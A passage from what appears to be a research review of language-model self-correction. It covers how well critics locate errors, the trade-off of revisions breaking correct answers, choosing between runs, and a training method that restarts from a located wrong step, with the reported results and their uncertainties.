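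Other results show that revision can work without the exact location of the error. Xi and colleagues asked their critic to judge each step but never rewarded it for finding the step with the error. The model that revised web pages without a critique also improved them.

In the running example, suppose the strict critic names the right step for 60 of the 80 wrong answers it flags, and the generator repairs 60% of those and 20% of the other 20. It would then repair 36 + 4 = 40 answers, which matches the 50% repair rate assumed earlier. Perfect localization would raise this to 48, a gain of 8. If the generator broke only 10% of the correct answers that the critic wrongly flags, instead of 30%, 27 more answers would stay correct, so at these rates protecting correct answers matters more than locating errors better.

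Locating the error can also help with that, by exposing doubtful flags. In the experiments where models judged their own answers, a model sometimes flagged a solution but then failed to find a faulty step in it. In runs that ended this way, revision had broken 51% of the initially correct answers and fixed only 2% of the wrong ones. In runs that used up all their attempts, it had broken 77% and fixed 5%. Samanta and colleagues therefore went back to the first answer in both cases. With this rule, self-correction fixed more answers than it broke, and it did better than two established methods for every model except the smallest.

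### Choosing answers and training generators

Choosing among finished answers only requires ranking them, not locating their errors, and a false alarm can't damage an answer that is already written. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two runs would have gained 7 to 11 points, more than perfectly timed interruptions would have. The comparison by Gan and colleagues also suggests that choosing well doesn't depend on locating errors well, since their model trained on final-answer labels was worse at locating errors but better at picking solutions.

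A real critic may achieve much less than a perfect one. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on tasks where one of two runs had succeeded. It picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and in 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to tell whether it did better than guessing. Choosing between attempts also fails when every attempt is wrong, but a repair can still help in those cases.

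The location of an error can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a single reward for the final answer usually applies to the whole solution, including the correct steps. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead had the model identify the first wrong step in a failed solution, sampled four new continuations from just before that step, and trained only on the new text. They also sampled four solutions from scratch. They compared this method with restarting from a random step and with standard training, using roughly the same amount of computing for each.

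The theory behind the method assumes an oracle that identifies the points where a better next step would clearly improve the outcome. If these points make up a share p of all points, the oracle multiplies the number of samples needed for one guaranteed improvement by p². At p = 20%, training needs 1/25 as many samples. A model that locates its own errors only approximates this oracle.

Training on 400 olympiad problems with restarts from the named step gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and six of ten for OLMo-3-7B. The researchers say random restarts did about as well as standard training, which suggests that the choice of step matters. However, many of the differences are uncertain. On physics questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 45.5% with restarts from the named step and 39.8% with random restarts, but the standard deviations over three training runs were about 12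 and 13 points. On olympiad problems, the kind used for training, all three methods scored slightly below the untrained Qwen model.

In a separate programming experiment, training with named restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than the alternatives. The evaluation reused the 383 training problems with different test cases, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on new problems.

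In that experiment, about half of the located steps came after the first error, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of restarts at or before the first error, compared with 16.3% of later restarts. If the restart point explained the whole difference, perfect localization would raise the overall success rate from roughly 22% to 29%.
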